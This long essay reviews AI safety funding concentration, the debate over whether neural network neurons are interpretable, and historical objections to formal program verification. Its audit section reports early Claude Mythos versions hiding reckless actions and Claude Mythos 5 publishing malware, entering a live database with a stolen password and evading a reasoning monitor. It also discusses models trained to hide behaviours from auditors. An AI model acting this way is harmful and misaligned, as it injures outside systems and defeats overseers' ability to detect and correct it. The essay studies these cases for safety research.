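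Funders with different names can also share a donor. The Survival and Flourishing Fund used to rely on Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. In its main 2026 round, Tallinn is paying $34.1 million and Moskovitz $29 million. Both are also backing the first round of Lightcone Commons. The research group FAR.AI received over $30 million in commitments in 2025. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) names Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among its main supporters. Having several funders protects FAR.AI if one withdraws, but their support is weaker evidence if they rely on the same advisers.

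The table leaves out government funding and what AI companies spend on their own alignment teams, which may be a lot. The UK AI Security Institute runs the Alignment Project, a fund of over £27 million whose backers include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Schmidt Sciences. OpenAI says it supports the fund partly because the institute already had many expert-reviewed proposals. Letting the institute choose gives OpenAI less control over who gets the money, but it also means that more money depends on the same reviews. The companies had earlier joined philanthropists in a fund of just over $10 million, according to Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. ARIA, a British government agency for high-risk research, set aside £59 million for a programme based on guaranteed-safe AI, though it has since changed its plan.

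Much of the new AI safety funding may come from people who own shares in AI companies. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reported in September that a possible $40 billion a year depended on two stock-market listings. Anthropic has since listed its shares. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that Tallinn's and Moskovitz's wealth also depends heavily on AI. If so, a crash in AI shares would hit most of the field's funders at once, however many there are.

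### Do shared funders make opinions less independent?

Nobody has measured how social pressure and funding shape consensus in alignment research, but a newcomer could learn what good research looks like from the same organisation that later decides whether to fund theirs. They can start with a course from BlueDot Impact, which receives money from Coefficient Giving and in September 2026 took over Coefficient's grants for people changing careers. They can then join MATS, a programme that pairs new researchers with experienced mentors, and choose to work with Coefficient's technical safety team, which made more than $150 million in grants in 2025. According to MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, fellows help to investigate grants and to shape the team's strategy and future calls for proposals.

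That resembles the step in Holman and Bruner's model where newcomers learn from whoever is most productive. But MATS has many mentors who disagree with each other, and applicants choose mentors whose views they already like. A survey that found fellows agreeing with their mentors wouldn't show whether the mentors had persuaded them. It would help to ask fellows the same questions before they start and a year after they finish, and to compare them with applicants who narrowly missed a place.

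Large grants can also set a topic's direction. In July 2026 Coefficient announced $160 million for a new organisation called Resolution. Richard Ngo, an alignment researcher, thinks it could become the "rallying point" for principled alignment research while giving people less freedom to explore than he would like. He accepts that it is reasonable to hire people for research directions someone has already worked out. By comparison, the first round of the Corrigibility Research Fund, which supports research on AI that lets people correct it, gave eight of more than 100 applicants a total of $132,000, less than a thousandth of Resolution's grant.

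If shared training and funding make researchers' errors more alike, their opinions are more correlated and count as fewer independent opinions. Agreement alone doesn't prove this, since people also agree when they have all noticed a real problem. A survey could test for it by comparing researchers who depend on Coefficient for funding with those who don't, such as academics with permanent jobs. If both groups doubt an agenda for the same reasons, shared funding probably isn't the cause.

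How a funder makes decisions matters as well as who supplies the money. Several large funders, including Coefficient and Macroscopic, mostly find projects themselves, so a researcher with an unpopular idea can't rely on a good application. The Survival and Flourishing Fund lets about 40 people each approve small, fast grants from their own budgets of $400,000 to $500,000. If each person independently had a 5% chance of liking an odd proposal, there would be an 87% chance that at least one would approve it. A committee that required a majority would almost never approve it. But a bad proposal with the same 5% chance per person would be just as likely to get funded. The 87% estimate is also too high if the 40 people think alike.

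### The median researcher

John Wentworth, who works on the theory of agency, is more pessimistic about how opinions spread. He thinks roughly average researchers, rather than the best ones, decide which ideas become popular in a field. His example is psychology before many of its famous results failed to replicate, when weak studies spread because the typical psychologist couldn't recognise bad statistics, even though the best could. He thinks a large increase in government funding would cause the same problem in alignment, because people doing useless research would soon outnumber everyone else and set the standards for the next grants.

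This could affect a poll. Suppose 100 researchers vote on an agenda. Ten of them are right 90% of the time, and the other 90 guess at random. The majority of all 100 would be right only about three times in four, while a majority of the ten good judges would almost always be right.

Critics replied that average researchers don't have to judge everything if they can tell whom to follow, just as an average engineer can see whose machine works and copy it. Some said that a few senior people have far more influence than the median researcher. Others said that many psychologists knew their methods were weak but had careers to protect, so better incentives would help more than cleverer people. One critic pointed out that machine learning still makes progress even though it is huge and gets a lot of public money. Another suspected that any theory in which a small group of outsiders is smarter than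 everyone else is flattering to the outsiders.

Wentworth responds to the comparison with machine learning by arguing that alignment researchers lack a good way to check whether they are making progress. That is a reasonable answer for agent foundations but a weaker one for interpretability, where people can at least test whether a tool finds what someone has hidden in a model. It also counts against him, because if nobody can tell good alignment research from bad, a small group of dissenters can't easily show that its research is good. His argument is a reason to give less weight to how many researchers hold a view, and to ask which researchers have been right about things that others could check.

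### Funders can be right, and dissenters have interests too

An agenda may lack money because funders considered it carefully and rejected it. Scores from National Institutes of Health panels partly predicted which grants would lead to important papers. Manifund estimates that Coefficient has the equivalent of 75 people working on AI, and funders see plans and unpublished results that outsiders don't. If funders are good judges, money will go to better agendas, those agendas will grow, and most experts will favour them for good reasons. To outsiders, this looks the same as a biased funder building a consensus. The two can be told apart by checking the funder's past decisions, including some of the proposals it turned down, but no alignment funder has published such a check.

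Funders also don't all want the same thing. Macroscopic supports research on AI welfare and on cooperation between AI systems. Astralis takes no money from the major AI companies or their employees. Lightcone Commons's evaluators include Ngo and Yudkowsky, neither of whom is known for following the majority. Coefficient says that by default it gives away its shares in the AI companies it invests in, so that it has no financial interest in the policies it supports.

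People who reject the consensus also have incentives. A critic of a popular agenda gets attention, and a supporter of an unpopular one can become its leading expert within a year or two. Some have a product to sell, as Goodfire does with interpretability, and an AI company has a stronger case for continuing its work if technical alignment research looks promising. Negative verdicts can also attract funding. Tallinn's funding priorities include efforts to restrict AI, and an organisation that campaigns for restrictions has a stronger case if the research looks hopeless.

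These interests are a reason to look for evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's honesty. Many of the industry-funded cardiologists helped lead the trial that showed the drugs were killing people. They had money and reputations at stake, but the trial measured deaths, so its result didn't depend on their preferred measure of success.

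## Interpretability: scepticism tested by results

Mechanistic interpretability is the easiest of the three agendas to check, because researchers can try its tools on today's AI models and compare them with simpler methods. Critics have attacked it for several reasons since 2023, and by late 2026 there was enough evidence to judge some of their objections.

### Theories of impact and sparse autoencoders

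In August 2023 Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, a French AI safety researcher, published *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*. He examined supporters' reasons for the research, such as catching deceptive AIs, auditing models and predicting what future systems will do. In most cases he thought another method would do the job better, or that the tools would fail where people needed them most. He mainly argued that interpretability would do little for safety. He also thought it was attracting too many newcomers, which is a claim about the value of adding another researcher. Neither claim implies that networks are impossible to interpret.

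Many interpretability researchers were then working on a more basic problem. Each neuron in a network outputs a number, its activation. If every neuron responded to one concept, researchers could interpret a network by labelling its neurons, but many neurons seemed to respond to several unrelated things, which is called polysemanticity. The leading explanation was superposition, which means that a network represents more features than its activations have dimensions (*superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*). Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) studied superposition in small artificial networks in *Toy Models of Superposition*.

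Two neurons can store three concepts in this way. Give each concept a pair of activations:

- A = (1, 0)
- B = (−0.5, 0.87)
- C = (−0.5, −0.87)

The network checks for a concept by multiplying each neuron's activation by the matching number in the concept's pair, adding the results, and counting anything negative as zero. If only one concept is present, the check gives 1 for that concept and 0 for the other two. If A and B are both present, each shows up at half strength, and if all three are present, the activations cancel out and the network detects nothing. So superposition is useful when concepts rarely occur together, but it makes the neurons hard to label, because the first neuron is active for each of the three concepts.

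A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to undo this packing. It converts the activations x into a much longer list of features, nearly all of them zero, and then tries to rebuild x from the list. A common version minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (sum of the feature values)

where x̂ is the rebuilt version of x, and a higher λ forces the autoencoder to use fewer features. In the example above, a perfect autoencoder would find one feature for each of A, B and C.

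Real autoencoders lost a lot of information. Bushnaq (2024) reported in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that replacing the activations at a single layer of a language model with an autoencoder's reconstructions usually made the model's predictions about as bad as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Researchers who studied the features were therefore missing much of what the model used.

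In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported a test of whether the features were useful anyway. The team wanted to detect harmful intent in users' requests, including kinds of requests absent from the detector's training data. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's activations, did this almost perfectly. Classifiers built from a few autoencoder features did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar requests, and training the autoencoders on chat data closed only about half the gap. *Methodological disaster zone* also cites an earlier result in which autoencoders did worse than simple baselines on AxBench, a set of tests for detecting concepts and steering models.

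The DeepMind team then gave autoencoders lower priority, but its test had favoured probes in one respect. Researchers need labelled examples of a concept to train a probe, so they must already know what to look for. The team still expected autoencoders to be useful for exploration, where they might reveal something nobody had thought to look for.

### Optimists and sceptics in 2025

A month later Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published a much more hopeful essay. He thought recent advances made it possible to understand AI systems before they became overwhelmingly powerful, and Anthropic aimed for interpretability to reliably detect most problems in models by 2027. But even he thought interpretability might succeed too late, because the field might need five to ten years to produce something like an accurate brain scan for AI, and extremely capable AI might arrive sooner.

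In May 2025 Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott published *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*. They argued that large AI models are complex systems, like brains or economies, whose behaviour comes from a huge number of small interactions, and that nobody should expect to compress all that into an explanation short enough for a person to understand. They also argued that a decade of work had produced little of practical use, and that researchers should study a model's overall representations instead of its smallest parts. Hendrycks had helped to develop this competing approach.

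The compression argument comes close to a claim of impossibility, but it only counts against explaining everything at once. Engineers find faults in modern computer chips even though nobody can hold a chip's full design in their head. However, engineers design chips in separate blocks so that people can understand them piece by piece, whereas nobody designed the insides of a trained network. The argument is therefore stronger against full reverse-engineering than against explaining how a model does one particular thing.

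Christopher Potts, a Stanford professor who works on interpretability, answered several such objections in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (August 2025). He argued that neural networks should be easier to understand than living things, which biologists haven't given up on, because people built the networks and have full access to them. He also listed cases where interpretability had helped improve models, such as work on how language models copy patterns from earlier in a text, which led to better network designs.

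But Potts had no good answer to the objection that the field wasn't making AI safer. When an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o flatter its users excessively, people noticed the problem from the model's behaviour and fixed it by changing its training and instructions. As far as the public knew, nobody had used a circuit or an internal feature to find or fix it. If his livelihood depended on assessing a model's risks, Potts would rely on behavioural testing in the near term and invest in interpretability for later. Because Potts supports interpretability, his view is better evidence for Segerie's position than another critic's agreement would be.

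In December 2025 DeepMind's team went further in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. It said it would stop aiming for complete reverse-engineering, choose problems that matter for safety, measure progress on tasks with clear results, and try the simplest method first. The team judged full reverse-engineering a poor use of its time but didn't claim to have shown that it was impossible, and it continued to look inside models.

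### A second look at the neurons

Autoencoders became popular because researchers had given up on reading neurons directly. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay by Nick Cammarata, argues that they gave up for bad reasons and that the field misread its best-known examples of superposition. Cammarata works at the interpretability company Goodfire and previously worked at OpenAI. In 2019, he and Chris Olah found the circuit that first introduced many researchers to superposition.

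The most famous polysemantic neuron was in InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network, and responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers saw no connection between the two. Cammarata now thinks the neuron was detecting a V shape common to both, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review.

The 2019 circuit seemed to show a car feature spreading across unrelated dog neurons in the next layer. Cammarata and Olah thought the network was storing the feature there for later neurons to recover. Cammarata has since found that no later neuron recovers it. He never saw a second circuit of this kind and doesn't know of anyone who has published one.

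Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 at the same size and on the same data, but with later design improvements that help deep layers learn. He found 99% to 100% of the last layer's neurons easy to interpret. In the original network, almost none of that layer's neurons were interpretable, which had looked like strong evidence of superposition. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smaller networks responded to broader categories, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, whereas superposition would lead one to expect them to combine more unrelated things.

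Cammarata treats the positive and negative activations of a language model's neuron as separate "poles", because they can mean different things, and estimates how many functions each pole has. In preliminary checks of Qwen3-32B, an open model from China, about 90% of poles had one main function, about 7% had two related functions, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. By contrast, a 2023 project he started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. In an Anthropic study from the same year, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability.

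Better tools and newer models probably explain part of the difference, but the studies also measured different things. The results depend heavily on what counts as one job. One neuron in Cammarata's essay first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which contains neither string. He regards this as one job that grew new branches, while a stricter judge might count two. He acknowledges that the percentages depend on where one sets such thresholds and whether one counts weak activations.

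People can also find patterns that aren't there. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) is named after a brain-scanning study in which standard statistics showed signs of social emotion in a dead fish. The paper describes how several interpretability methods, including sparse autoencoders, can produce plausible explanations of untrained networks with random weights. A reader who finds a description of what a neuron does convincing should therefore ask whether it predicts anything.

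### Tests of readable neurons

Researchers at Stanford and the non-profit research lab Transluce had tested part of the idea before the essay appeared. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied how a version of the Llama model chooses between verbs such as "is" and "are". They estimated how much each neuron influenced the choice, kept the most influential ones working normally, and fixed the rest at their average activations. About 200 neurons were enough to preserve almost all of the model's preference for the right verb, and disabling them removed almost all of it.

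Autoencoder features had seemed to give much smaller circuits than neurons, but earlier comparisons had put neurons at a disadvantage by using the output of each block of neurons, after the network had mixed their signals together. Arora and colleagues used the neurons' own activations and found circuits about a hundred times smaller than those built from block outputs. A more accurate way of estimating influence closed the rest of the gap with autoencoders. Critics had judged neurons by a weak test, much as critics of early neural networks had judged the idea by its simplest version.

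In November 2026 Goodfire published *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a technical companion to Cammarata's essay. The researchers studied a newer Qwen model with 35 billion parameters. It is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token (a word or part of a word) to a few of many groups of neurons. The researchers tested three ways neurons might have proved unusable.

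If weak activations mattered as much as strong ones, a description of only a neuron's strong activations would be incomplete. When Tigges and colleagues set the weakest 92.2% of expert-neuron activations for each token to zero, the model's loss, a measure of its prediction errors, rose by 2.9%. Bushnaq had warned, however, that a modest-looking rise in loss can equal the effect of much less training.

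A neuron might also have had too many roles to describe. To check, Tigges and colleagues traced which earlier neurons activated each neuron and which later neurons used its output, then grouped the cases in which the neuron worked the same way. Most neurons had a single group, or one that mattered far more than the others. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons have several unrelated roles.

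Finally, descriptions of neurons might have been too vague to predict anything. AI agents experimented on neurons and wrote short descriptions of them. A separate AI model then used the descriptions to predict whether a neuron would fire in a passage, and was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text. But it is easier to tell a passage about Colorado from random text than from a passage about Utah. Also, if the predictions are wrong 5% of the time in each direction and a neuron fires strongly in 1 passage out of 100, only about 16% of the passages predicted to activate it would do so.

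In a harder test, Tigges and colleagues switched a neuron off and replaced its strong activations with ones predicted from its description. This repaired 73% of the damage that any such replacement could repair. Vague descriptions would have done badly, so this result is better evidence than the percentage of neurons that seem to have one job.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), two researchers at Anthropic, reached a similar conclusion in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* by looking at what neurons contribute to a model's output. They describe a neuron that is active for two seemingly unrelated things, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the Gospel of John. In both cases, the neuron adds "John" to the output. In their samples, neurons added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. Facts usually depended on many neurons, but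 those neurons generally represented related concepts.

### Does it get harder with size?

Goodfire's figures on weak activations came from a single model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), an online post from 28 November 2026, reported the same kind of measurement for 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. It measured how many neurons each model has to keep on each token if its loss may rise by no more than 2.9%. The table gives the results for the four families of ordinary models, which have no router.

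| Family | Smallest and largest model | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million and 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 and 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 and 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 and 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

The share of neurons that a model needs falls with size, from 37.9% to 21.5% in Gemma 3, but larger models have so many more neurons that the number needed still rises. Someone who spent one minute on each of the 286,000 neurons would need more than two working years to cover a single token. AI agents could do much of that reading, and answering many questions takes far fewer neurons, as the 200-neuron circuit for verbs shows. Still, explaining everything a model does will probably take more work as models grow.

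inneratom-ai also found that Goodfire's own model looked less sparse with all of its active neurons included. Goodfire had left one group of neurons, which processes every token, untouched. Counting that group, Goodfire's rule kept about 18% of the active neurons instead of 7.8%, although ranking all the neurons together reduced the share needed to 12%. In two other mixture-of-experts models, neurons seemed selective largely because the router had already sorted the tokens. That check hasn't yet covered Goodfire's model, where sorting may matter less.

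These measurements cast doubt on how sparse the models are, but they don't test whether 90% of poles have one main job, since a model could need many neurons that are each easy to interpret. inneratom-ai plans to check the 90% figure in a later study. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), another reply to Goodfire, points out that outsiders can't tell whether the techniques would work on leading companies' models, whose designs aren't public.

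### From labelled neurons to an explained model

According to *Media Monitor*, Potts dismissed Cammarata's essay as little more than a hunch that didn't make the underlying problems any easier. Jacob Hilton, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center, estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a top model's workings, and thought the essay gave the public an unrealistic picture. Neel Nanda, who leads DeepMind's interpretability team, found it interesting but not a reason to change his overall view of the field. All three commented before the November papers came out, so "a hunch" was a fairer description then than it is now.

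Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% can both be roughly right, because someone can know what most of a network's neurons respond to without knowing how those neurons work together to write a program or plan a lie. A million neurons have about 500 billion possible pairs, and much of a model's behaviour depends on larger combinations. Cammarata accepts that nobody knows how much combinations matter. Neither percentage has an agreed definition, and Hilton's is harder to check because nobody has said what 100% understanding would look like.

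Superposition may also remain elsewhere in the network. Neurons in different layers pass information through the residual stream, a shared list of numbers that each layer reads from and adds to. The stream has far fewer dimensions than the network has neurons. In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects compression in the stream but not in the neurons, partly because superposition everywhere would create too much noise.

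That would make individual neurons readable, but not the connections between them. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) explain why in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*. Every connection has to pass through the narrow stream, so two neurons or features that never work together can still appear strongly connected. Even a perfect list of features wouldn't remove these misleading connections. Turner and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, still described neurons as polysemantic in August 2026, three months before Shone and Dunlap's results.

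Goodfire has money at stake because it sells interpretability. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* also reports that the company had been discussing a possible acquisition or partnership with OpenAI, whose chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. Goodfire would have had a reason to publish an encouraging essay whether or not neurons were readable, so the essay alone is weak evidence. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025 and would also gain from a higher sale price, so Shone and Dunlap's results aren't fully independent support. The results from Transluce and Stanford deserve more weight in this respect, although researchers there also gain if people take interpretability more seriously.

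Many researchers had accepted the case against neurons partly because of the same few examples, so their agreement reflected fewer independent opinions than it seemed to. They had other evidence, such as the very low scores of 2023, but the case was still weaker than its popularity suggested. This became clear only when one of the people who found the original circuit went back and checked what the rest of the network did with it.

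### What internal evidence has added to safety audits

Readable neurons would prove Segerie wrong only if they helped make AI safer. Shone and Dunlap tested this in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026). Neurons they selected without labelled examples detected harmful text better than keyword searches, but usually less well than trained classifiers. DeepMind had found the same weakness in autoencoders. But the neurons steered models' behaviour about as well as trained methods did, and helped an auditor find hidden behaviours that earlier researchers had deliberately trained into models.

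Shone and Dunlap also tested "unlearning" methods, which companies might use to remove dangerous knowledge from a model. Most of the methods seemed to hide knowledge about hacking instead of removing it. A company that only checked whether the model still answered dangerous questions might not notice the difference.

AI companies have begun to use evidence from their own models' internals. Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes rare cases where early versions of the model took reckless actions and appeared to hide them. Researchers examined some of these cases and found active features related to concealment, manipulation and avoiding suspicion. These features added information because the model's written reasoning had left its intentions unclear. But Anthropic used them to interpret cases it already knew about, and a feature labelled "concealment" may also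 be active when a model is merely processing text about concealment.

A more serious incident involved a later model, Claude Mythos 5, during a cybersecurity exercise. According to its instructions, it had no internet access, but a setup mistake had left it connected. It published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed, and then used a password from one of them to enter a security company's live database. In its written reasoning, it kept describing the internet as a simulation. When researchers showed separate copies of the model the same evidence one piece at a time, the copies judged 79% of it to be from real systems.

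Anthropic then looked for signs that the model had privately suspected the truth. One tool compares a model's activations with those that usually come before particular words. It detected signs of words like "probably" and "perhaps" at 11.6% of positions in sentences that called the environment simulated, and at 8.2% in comparable text. If the comparable text shows how often such signs appear when a model has no doubts, a sign is about 1.4 times as likely when the model has hidden doubts. Finding one would then raise the probability of hidden doubt from 50% to about 59%.

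A second tool translates activations into ordinary sentences. In 44 of the 234 steps (19%) where the model referred to a simulation, the translation suggested that the environment was real, and nothing in the surrounding text did. The translations are sometimes made up, so this figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often the tool produces the same result for a model that has no doubts. Anthropic called the evidence weak and inconclusive, and said it trusted the model's written reasoning and answers to questions more than these tools.

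However, monitoring a model's written reasoning can fail. Anthropic was also testing an automated monitor that checks models' reasoning for signs of sabotage or extreme recklessness. It would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as a simulation. A reliable tool for reading a model's internals would be most valuable in cases like this.

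Anthropic concluded that its pre-release auditing "did not warn us" of misbehaviour this serious. That conclusion covers all of its auditing, most of which concerns behaviour, and not just interpretability. Anthropic explained that it had never tested a security exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs of whether its environment was real or simulated. Tools that read a model's activations while it works can't show what it would do in a situation nobody has run. Analysing the network itself might, but that would require something closer to the full reverse-engineering that DeepMind's team stopped pursuing.

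### Which verdicts have held

The table gives the state of each negative verdict in early December 2026.

| Verdict | What it claims | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders detect harmful requests less well than simple probes (DeepMind) | Poor use of the next researcher | Held; neurons have a similar weakness |
| Most theories of impact fail (Segerie) | No help with safety | Weakened slightly; internal evidence has helped some audits |
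| Individual neurons are too tangled to read | Impossible without a second network | Weakened considerably |
| Full reverse-engineering isn't worth attempting now (DeepMind) | Poor use of the next researcher | Mostly held; neurons may make it cheaper |
| Large models are too complex to reverse-engineer (Hendrycks and Hiscott) | Close to impossible in principle | Untested for a whole model |
| Deceptive AIs will be able to hide from the tools (forum voters) | No help with safety in that case | Untested |

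DeepMind's result about autoencoders has held up best, and it came from a direct comparison on a defined task. The belief that neurons are unreadable, which has held up worst, combined real measurements with a general explanation that nobody had tested very thoroughly. Anyone who deferred to that belief in 2023 would probably have worked on autoencoders for the next three years. That research wasn't wasted, but if a few more people had checked neurons with better methods, they might have found out sooner that neurons were competitive with autoencoders.

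Segerie's case is harder to judge because he compared interpretability with other ways of making AI safer. The fact that interpretability helped some audits doesn't refute him if the same people could have achieved more with behavioural tests. The Mythos 5 incident gives him some support, since Anthropic was already using interpretability in its work on its models and still had no warning. The deadline for Amodei's goal is a year away, but Anthropic's internal tools gave only weak hints about an incident the company already knew about, so it is still far from reliably detecting most problems.

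The forum voters' statement is the most important untested one. The Mythos 5 incident doesn't test it, because Anthropic found no attempt by the model to conceal evidence of what it did. In a 2025 Anthropic experiment, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, one team trained a hidden goal into a model and three of four other teams found it. The team that failed had no access to the model's internals or its training data. But the successful teams had access to both, and nobody had trained the model to evade interpretability tools.

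In a better test, researchers would train some models to hide a behaviour from a named set of tools. Auditors who didn't know what the behaviour was would then look for it, half of them with the tools and half with behavioural tests alone. If the tools raised the auditors' success rate from 30% to 60%, about 40 models in each group would usually be enough to detect the difference.

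## Formal verification: objections old and new

Nobody can yet test whether formal verification would make advanced AI safe. But computer scientists argued through the 1970s and 1980s about whether it could work for ordinary software, and two large projects have since settled parts of that argument. Critics of verification for AI have revived some of the old objections, so it matters which ones proved correct.

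### How to prove that a program works

Suppose we want a program that finds the larger of two positive whole numbers, a and b. To verify it, we need four things:

- A specification, which describes a correct result. Here the result r must be at least as large as both numbers, so r ≥ a and r ≥ b.
- The program. If a ≥ b, return a. Otherwise, return b.
- A proof that the program meets the specification. If a ≥ b, the program returns a, which is at least as large as itself and as b. If a < b, it returns b, which is at least as large as itself and larger than a.
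- A checker, which is another program. It confirms that every step of the proof follows from earlier steps by an accepted rule of logic.

Checking a proof is much easier than finding one. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) mentions a checker only 300 lines long. People who trust the checker can use a proof without trusting whoever wrote it.

The proof covers every possible pair of numbers, which testing can't do because there are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ pairs of 64-bit numbers. The AI pioneer John McCarthy compared testing a program to "verifying a mathematical theorem by substituting numbers" in *Debug Proofs Instead of Programs* (1985). Programs that repeat steps need a longer proof, built around a statement that remains true after each repetition. McCarthy wrote in *The Very Idea of Program Verification* (1989) that Alan Turing and John von Neumann each proved a small program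 correct by this method, and that Robert Floyd put it in general form in 1967.

Even in this tiny example, a correct proof can mislead us if the specification leaves out something we wanted or the mathematics doesn't match the machine. A program that returned a + b would also meet the specification, because the sum of two positive numbers is larger than either. We forgot to require that r be one of the two numbers. And the proof that a + b is large enough relies on ordinary arithmetic, while a machine that stores numbers in eight bits would calculate 200 + 100 as 44.

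### "Bound to fail"

In the best-known attack on the field, *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979) called program verification "bound to fail". They pointed out that published proofs often contain mistakes. Alfred Kempe's proof that four colours are enough for any map stood for eleven years before Percy Heawood found the flaw. Mathematicians gain confidence in a theorem as colleagues read its proof, explain it to each other and use the result elsewhere. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis argued that nobody would do this for a proof about a program, because even a small program needs dozens of tedious pages of proof.

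De Millo and colleagues also denied that success with textbook algorithms would carry over to software in everyday use. They cited an estimate that more than half the code in a real system handles user interfaces and error messages. Specifications could be about as long as the programs and kept changing. The payroll of the French national railway, for example, involved more than 3,000 pay rates. Changing one line of a program might mean starting its proof again. They thought fully automatic verification was out of the question and noted that nobody had yet verified a working system.

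The lack of a verified system was only weak evidence in 1979, since Floyd's general method was just twelve years old. The argument about readers was weaker, because a machine can check a proof that no person would want to read, and simple proof checkers already existed.

Fetzer (1988), in *Program Verification*, raised a more basic objection. Mathematicians can prove things about an algorithm because it is an abstract object, but a running program is a physical process, and we can learn how it behaves only from experience. He concluded that a completely reliable guarantee of a program's performance was "not even a theoretical possibility".

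Ten researchers replied in a letter, *Editorial Process Verification* (Ardis, Basili and colleagues, 1989), which called Fetzer's article "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous". They said that nobody in the field promised an absolute guarantee. Fetzer answered that leading figures had, including Tony Hoare, one of the field's founders. Hoare had written that people could, in principle, work out all the consequences of running a program "in any given environment" from its text alone. Some of those quoting him left out the words "in any given environment", although much of the dispute was about the environment.

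The logician Jon Barwise tried to calm the dispute in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* (1989). He pointed out that all applied mathematics has the gap Fetzer described. Engineers calculate with a model of a bridge, and the bridge stands if the model is close enough. Models of computers are unusually good, because people design computers to behave like the model. But Barwise thought people had much worse models of a computer's users and surroundings, so a program can meet its specification and still be wrong for the job.

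In 1960 the American missile warning system mistook the rising moon for a massive attack. Smith (1985), in *The Limits of Correctness*, asks what it would have meant to prove that system correct. If the designers hadn't thought of the moon, they would have left it out of the specification, and the program could have met that specification and still reported an attack.

### Two systems that people did verify

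A compiler translates a program into instructions for a processor, and a faulty compiler can make a correct program misbehave. The computer scientist Xavier Leroy and his colleagues built CompCert, a compiler for most of the programming language C. They proved that the translated program behaves like the original, according to mathematical descriptions of C and of the processor's instructions. In 2009 Leroy estimated the effort at about three person-years. The team wrote 42,000 lines in the proof assistant Coq, and roughly three quarters of them were proof.

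Researchers at the University of Utah then tested CompCert and many other compilers on randomly generated programs and reported more than 300 bugs overall. They found none in CompCert's verified middle stages after about six years of processor time, according to a passage that a reader quotes under Lipton (2019), *A Polemical Overreach?*. Every other compiler they tested had bugs in those stages. They did find a mistake in CompCert's description of one processor, which left out a limit on the size of a number in an instruction. The proof was still valid, but CompCert sometimes produced instructions that the processor couldn't run.

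The other system, seL4, is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that keeps programs from interfering with each other. In 2009 an Australian team proved that its 8,700 lines of C do what the specification describes. Designing and writing the kernel had taken 2.2 person-years. The proof took about 11 person-years, and tools and libraries that other projects could reuse took about 9 more. The proof was about 200,000 lines long, or 23 lines for each line of C, and the team found 144 bugs while writing it.

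De Millo and colleagues had been partly right about changes. When the team added an operation that combined existing ones, updating the proof took less than a week. Another change affected less than 5% of the code but many of the kernel's basic assumptions, and verifying the kernel again took about a person-year. De Millo and colleagues were also right that specifications would be long. The one for seL4 was 4,900 lines, more than half the length of the C code.

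The original seL4 proof assumed that the compiler, the hardware, the start-up code and some hand-written low-level code were all correct. Later proofs removed the assumption about the compiler for some processors, but the proofs still don't cover timing. In 2018 researchers disclosed Spectre and Meltdown, flaws in common processors that let one program read another's secret data by measuring tiny delays. Fetzer had described this kind of gap between a mathematical model and a physical machine.

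Still, verified software held up well in practice. In an American military research programme, professional attackers repeatedly tried to break into vehicles, including a manned helicopter, that were protected by seL4 and other verified components. Ammann reports in *Safeguarded AI* (2026) that the components withstood the attacks.

| Objection from 1979 or 1988 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Nobody will read the proofs, so nobody will find their mistakes | Fell; machines check them |
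| No system that does real work can be verified | Fell, at least for small systems |
| Every change needs a new proof | Partly fell; costs ranged from days to a person-year |
| Most software will have to do without proofs | Held |
| No proof guarantees what a physical machine will do | Stands, though verified systems fail much less often |
| Nobody can prove that the specification is what people wanted | Stands |

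Lipton, one of the three critics, noted in 2019 that verification of large software systems was still rare forty years after their attack. At seL4's rate, a system with 10 million lines of code would need more than 12,000 person-years of proof, and Ammann writes that the effort has historically scaled poorly with size. Most software also turned out to need proofs less than Hoare had feared. In *Software quality*, Cook (2018) discusses a later paper in which Hoare asked why unproved programs had become so reliable. Cook's answer is partly that most bugs do little harm, so removing all of them would rarely be worth the cost.

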